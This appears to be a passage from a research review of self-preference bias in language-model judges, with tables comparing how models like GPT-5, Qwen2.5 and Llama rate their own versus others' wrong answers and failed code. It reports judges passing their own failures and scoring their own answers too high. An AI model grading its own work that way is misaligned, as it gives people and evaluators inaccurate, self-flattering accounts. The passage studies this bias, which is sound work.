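The small total comes partly from positive and negative surpluses cancelling out. Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 have a surplus significantly above zero and 21 have a surplus of zero or less. All five Qwen2.5 judges have a significant surplus on MMLU, and so do all three judges on translation and on truthfulness. It would be fairer to say that some judges favour themselves quite a lot and many don't.

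The paper attributes the other 89.6% to uncertainty: a judge that can't solve a problem votes more or less at random. As evidence, it shows that judges are about equally uncertain whether the wrong answer in the pair is their own or another model's. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the probability of voting for the wrong answer. But H(0.7) and H(0.3) are equal. A judge that gave its own wrong answers 70% and other models' wrong answers 30% would be equally uncertain both times and have a surplus of 40 points, so equal entropy can't tell us much about bias.

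Some of these errors also look like confident mistakes rather than guesses. When the right solution to a maths problem came from Mistral 7B, a small model, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong solution with 99.6% probability and for other models' wrong solutions with 94.7% probability. Perhaps Mistral's solutions were badly explained.

### Does the judge just repeat its own mistake?

Suppose a model rates B as the most likely answer to a question, but the correct answer is A. It will write B when answering and vote for B when judging. If the stand-in's wrong answer is C, the judge has no particular reason to vote for it. The difference in its votes will look like self-preference, even though the judge would have voted for B no matter who wrote it.

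Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by keeping only the stand-ins that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that the two texts differed only in reasoning and wording. In a separate check, they kept only the two stand-ins whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's. These are the surpluses for six of the eleven judges, in percentage points, averaged over maths, code and MMLU.

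| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −9.6 | −9.1 | −4.6 |

If repeated mistakes had caused the surpluses, the surpluses should have disappeared when both texts gave the same answer. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus shrank by about as much as chance could explain, but Qwen2.5-32B's didn't change and Llama 3.3 70B's tripled. These three large models apparently favoured something in their own reasoning or wording that was missing when another model gave the same wrong answer. Three other judges went from a surplus to a deficit, but each surplus had been less than one point.

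Answer quality could explain these surpluses. The judges with the largest surpluses are strong models, whose explanations are probably better than the average stand-in's even when the conclusion is wrong. Weak judges such as Gemma 2 9B probably write worse explanations than the average stand-in, and their surpluses are negative. The comparison with models of similar accuracy also suggests that quality matters, because the largest surpluses, both positive and negative, shrink. Only Qwen2.5-72B's surplus is still about two standard errors above zero. Roytburg and colleagues treat the three sets of results as equivalent, which seems too generous. Nobody has yet combined the two restrictions, and doing so would leave few examples.

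Reasoning before voting helps a judge notice that it was wrong, but it is less clear that reasoning removes the surplus. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's illegitimate rate on maths fell from 56.9% to 19.3% when it reasoned step by step before voting. In the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues, reasoning doubled the same judge's surplus on maths, from 9.4 to 18.9 points, and raised Qwen2.5-14B's from −2.8 to 18.4. On MMLU, however, the rerun found that reasoning lowered the surplus for all five judges tested, a better result than the paper's text suggests.

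### Failed tests within quality bands

The judges above are mostly small or medium-sized models from 2024. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests twelve newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and doesn't ask them to compare answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins show the judge one output and one yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a program passes a certain test. They then look at criteria that the output fails:

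ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A lenient judge passes too many failures by everyone, which cancels out.

| Judge | Task | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Code | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
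| Llama 4 Maverick | Code | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| GPT-5 | Health advice | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| GPT-5 | Following instructions | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Following instructions | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 |

Differences between small rates can look large when expressed as ratios. For example, Llama 4 Maverick has a lower ratio on code than GPT-5 has on health advice, but its gap is 20 percentage points and GPT-5's is 3. GPT-5's result on code is large both as a ratio and as a gap.

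GPT-5 writes good programs, so its failures may be subtle enough that any judge would miss them. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into bands by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5 had failures in five bands. Its ratio was between 7 and 15 in the four harder ones, and in the easiest it passed none of its own failures. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was 6.0 overall but less steady, dropping from 8.4 in one hard band to 1.1 in the next. On health advice, the researchers compared each judge only with models from the same third of the quality ranking. This lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.38 and Qwen3 235B's from 1.12 to 0.95, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.90 to 1.13.

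They also compared GPT-5 with one similar model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

This controls for how hard the test is, but two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote its program, it may misread it the same way when it judges. It will then mark its own failed program as correct while still catching failures in other programs. The study has no check like the one with identical wrong answers, so it can't rule this out.

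Two of its results suggest that much of GPT-5's ratio doesn't come from favouring its own work. GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, was 6.0 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but 9.0 times as likely to pass GPT-5's. When five judges from different companies, including GPT-5, voted on each test, the majority still passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as unrelated models'. GPT-5's mistakes are evidently hard for these judges to spot. The drop from GPT-5's 20.2 to the panel's 4.2 means that something specific to GPT-5 may also contribute, either favouritism or a misreading the other four judges didn't share.

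The difference between recognised and unrecognised outputs was large on code (1.88 against 0.72) but much smaller elsewhere. For instructions, the ratios were nearly the same, at 1.16 and 1.09. For health advice they were 1.01 and 0.78, so the judges did not favour the answers they recognised and were stricter than usual with the ones they didn't. All of these figures exclude GPT-5 and the Claude models. As with the code results, a judge may have identified an output as its own because it already rated that output highly.

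### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) asked whether a model resists a correction to something it has just written. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. Four mid-range models wrote drafts. The researchers kept drafts that broke an instruction and, for each one, found a single small edit that, according to the checker, fixed the problem without breaking anything else.

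The author then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, where its draft appeared as its own previous turn. A model from another company saw the same draft and edit in a new conversation, without being told who had written them. Neither model knew that the edit was a verified fix. Because the author didn't need to recognise its text, this is a fairly direct test of whether knowing that it wrote something makes a model defend it.

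Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own work, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), where a positive value would mean that models rejected a larger share of the edits when the draft was their own. In 38 of the 39 reasons they gave for rejecting edits to their own work, the models pointed to a flaw in the edit, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme scheme.

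The study's weak point is that it compared each author model with a different model. Author models from all four families rejected 14% to 18% of the edits, while the models they were compared with rejected 9% to 44%. The most extreme rate came from the 13 drafts by Llama 3.3 70B, and without them the overall gap would be about −1 point. The study is therefore decent evidence against a strong reluctance to accept corrections, but the gap is probably negative because the comparison models rejected edits so often, rather than because author models were especially willing to accept them. Those high rejection rates could also hide a few points of real reluctance.

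### Why the studies give different answers

Part of the disagreement disappears when the studies use the same task. Pombal and colleagues also used IFEval, where only two of their twelve judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, had a ratio clearly above 1. The median gap between own and others' failures was about 5 percentage points. Their striking results come from code, where a judge has to work out what a program does and can easily repeat a misunderstanding it had when writing the program. There is much less room for this in IFEval, where a judge might only check whether a text contains commas.

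The decisions also differ. A model that accepts an edit keeps nearly all of its draft, but in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues, a judge can vote for the right answer only by voting against its own. Pombal and colleagues tried several ways of judging on IFEval and found clearly more self-preference when judges chose between two outputs than when they graded them separately.

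The bias also depends on the judge model, though it's hard to say how much. Most of the largest surpluses and ratios come from strong models, and Guey and Bougault avoided the strongest models, which make too few mistakes on IFEval. But strong models' wrong answers are the most convincing, so imperfect quality matching will make strong judges look more biased than they are.

The studies also hold different things fixed. Roytburg and colleagues keep the judge and change the text, so any difference between the texts can be mistaken for bias. Guey and Bougault compare different judges on the same text, where the same mistake can arise if one judge is stricter than another. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, also compares judges on the same text, but it has each judge rank a set of answers and compares the ranks each answer receives. Strict and lenient judges have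 the same number of low ranks to give, which removes most of the problem with strictness.

The health scores in the study by Pombal and colleagues allow a similar correction. For each answer, they took the difference between a judge's score and that of a panel of five judges, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models. By this measure, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high, and Llama 4 Maverick scored its own only 0.2 points too low. A 4.6-point bonus could change the order of the leading models in a ranking. The correction still can't distinguish a judge that favours its own answers from one that disagrees with the panel about what good health advice is.
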